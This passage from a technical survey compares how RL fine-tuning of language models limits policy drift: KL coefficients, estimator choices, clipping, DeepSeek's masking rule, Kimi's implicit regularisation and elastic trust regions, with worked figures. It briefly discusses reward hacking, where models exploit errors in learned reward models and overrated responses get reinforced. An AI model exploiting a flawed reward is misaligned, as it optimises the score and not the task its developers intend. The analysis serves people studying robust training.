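| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Mathematics | Rule-based | Reference policy | Weak or zero |
| Lambert, OLMo-2-7B run | Reasoning | Rule-based | No penalty | 0 |

*Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, used a still smaller nonzero KL coefficient, 0.0001, in its GRPO runs. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

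### Why equal coefficients can differ in strength

The coefficients in the table are smaller by a factor of ten or more for rule-based rewards than for learned ones, but they are not all applied in the same way. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, PPO-style training usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO usually adds it directly to the training loss.

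This difference matters most for long responses. If a policy differs from its reference by an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 24-token story continuation is 1.2 nats from the reference and a 10,000-token solution is 500 nats from it. With β = 0.02, a penalty summed over the response subtracts 0.024 from the reward in the first case and 10 in the second. The second penalty far exceeds a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that PPO's penalty may discourage long responses, which its developers wanted to allow.

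Reward scaling also changes the effective strength of the KL coefficient β. In *DeepSeek-R1*, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, while in *DeepSeek-V3.2* it only subtracts the average. If one of 16 answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. The same β is therefore about four times weaker relative to this advantage when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

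The formula used to estimate KL can also affect training. A common estimate for each sampled token is x − ln x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. If these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001, x is 100, and a gradient step to reduce this estimate pushes the token's probability up with weight x − 1 = 99. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the estimate to account for how changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples. This reduces the weight to ln x ≈ 4.6 when the token is sampled from the current policy.

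DeepSeek's developers found that the uncorrected KL estimate could make updates noisy and training unstable. Some of the benefit that other developers attribute to removing the KL penalty may therefore come from removing a poor estimate of its gradient.

### Does the type of reward explain the pattern?

One explanation for the pattern is that rule-based rewards need weaker KL limits because they contain fewer errors to exploit. Lambert supports this view, and DeepSeek's training of R1 fits it. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had found such models easy to exploit in large-scale training, and it kept training on preference rewards short.

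The best controlled evidence comes from a school math experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. Unlike the developers' reports, the experiment varied the reward while keeping the task and the policies the same. The KL penalty raised accuracy when a language model judged the answers, but not when a rule checked them.

Training on a learned reward does not always require a KL penalty against the reference policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments with a learned reward and no explicit KL penalty. Its method, which guards against errors in the reward, reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The method replaced the KL penalty with another safeguard, so the result does not show that training on an ordinary learned reward is safe without a KL penalty.

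Rule-based rewards can also leave out important qualities. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning because checking the final answer did not penalise this. For R1, the developers added a reward for consistent use of the target language, although it slightly reduced performance. A KL penalty might have reduced the mixing, but it would also have restrained useful changes in reasoning.

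Developers have other reasons to drop the penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement. In TMax, a recipe for models that operate a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-developers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0.

The reports suggest that a strong KL penalty is less necessary when a reliable rule checks the answer. They do not establish how much weaker the penalty can be, because runs with different types of reward also differ in response length, reward scaling and algorithm.

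### Restraint without a reference penalty

Training runs without a KL penalty against a reference model often still limit the size of each update. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on language models that use tools while reasoning, lists a KL coefficient of zero but describes clipping.

When training involves many rounds of tool use, the main concern is often how far the policy has moved from the one that generated the data. Lambert reports that TMax became less stable beyond ten model turns, while runs with fewer than five showed no such instability. A long task may finish after the policy has changed, and the software that generates responses can assign them slightly different probabilities than the training software does. A KL penalty measured from the starting model does not directly correct either mismatch.

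*DeepSeek-V3.2* combines clipping with a rule that excludes some responses from the update. The rule averages ln(π_old/π) over a response's tokens and excludes the response if its advantage is negative and the average exceeds a threshold. π_old comes from the sampling software, so the average also includes any mismatch between that software and the training software. The developers report that the rule improved stability in some settings.

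This rule keeps responses with positive advantages in the update, however far the policy has moved. That makes sense when a reliable check identifies correct answers. But a response that a learned reward overrates is likely to have a positive advantage, so the rule would not block the update that reinforces it.

The description "no KL penalty" can also hide a limit measured from a recent policy. Lambert reports that the recipes for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Huang and colleagues, however, analyse the training methods of the 2025 Kimi models as implicit KL regularisation. These methods fit the logarithm of a probability ratio to the reward, in effect minimising

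[R − b − β ln(π/π_recent)]²

where b is a baseline such as the average reward. If a response scores 0.5 above the baseline and β is 0.5, the loss is lowest when its probability is 2.7 times its value under the recent policy. Raising the probability further increases the loss. The method therefore sets a finite target for the change, even without a separate KL term.

### Elastic trust regions

A fixed clipping margin treats a surprising success and an ordinary failure alike. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, proposed elastic trust regions, which vary the margin with the strength of the training signal:

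margin = 0.2 + 0.1 tanh(A) + 0.1 × 4p(1 − p)

Here A is the response's advantage and p is the share of correct answers in its group. The tanh function keeps the second term between −0.1 and 0.1. The third term is largest when half the answers are correct, which allows more change on problems of medium difficulty.

The derivation starts from a KL budget that gives less weight to divergence where the signal is strong. This gives a margin proportional to the square root of signal strength, but the method uses the simpler sum above instead. The table applies the formula to groups of eight answers, the size used in the experiments, with rewards of +1 and −1.

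| Correct answers in the group | Margin for a correct answer | Margin for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to tighter limits on wrong answers. With these settings, however, a wrong answer gets a tighter limit only if its margin is below 0.2, which requires six or seven of the eight answers to be correct. On harder problems, the method loosens the limit for both correct and wrong answers, so tighter limits cannot explain its gains there.

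The experiments compared the method with fixed margins of 0.2 and 0.28, training three models on mathematics problems. The next table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Fixed, 0.2 | Fixed, 0.28 | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.1% | 48.7% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 33.8% | 41.2% | 42.4% |

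The elastic margin had the best average for every model, but not the best result on every benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a fixed margin of 0.28 gave much of the same gain over a margin of 0.2. The results table doesn't report variation between runs, so small differences may be noise.

The method also affected exploration. The policy's randomness fell almost to zero with a fixed margin of 0.2, while with a fixed margin of 0.28 it fluctuated and kept rising late in training. With the elastic margin, it fell at first and then stabilised or recovered. Responses settled at about 3,500 tokens with the elastic margin, compared with more than 5,000 with the fixed margin of 0.2.

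These runs kept a reference penalty with β = 0.001, so they do not show how the elastic margin works alone. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for all three models, but each had fewer than 10 billion parameters and was tested only on tasks with rule-based rewards. A learned reward would add a problem, because the formula gives a wider margin to responses with high advantages, including those that the reward overrates.
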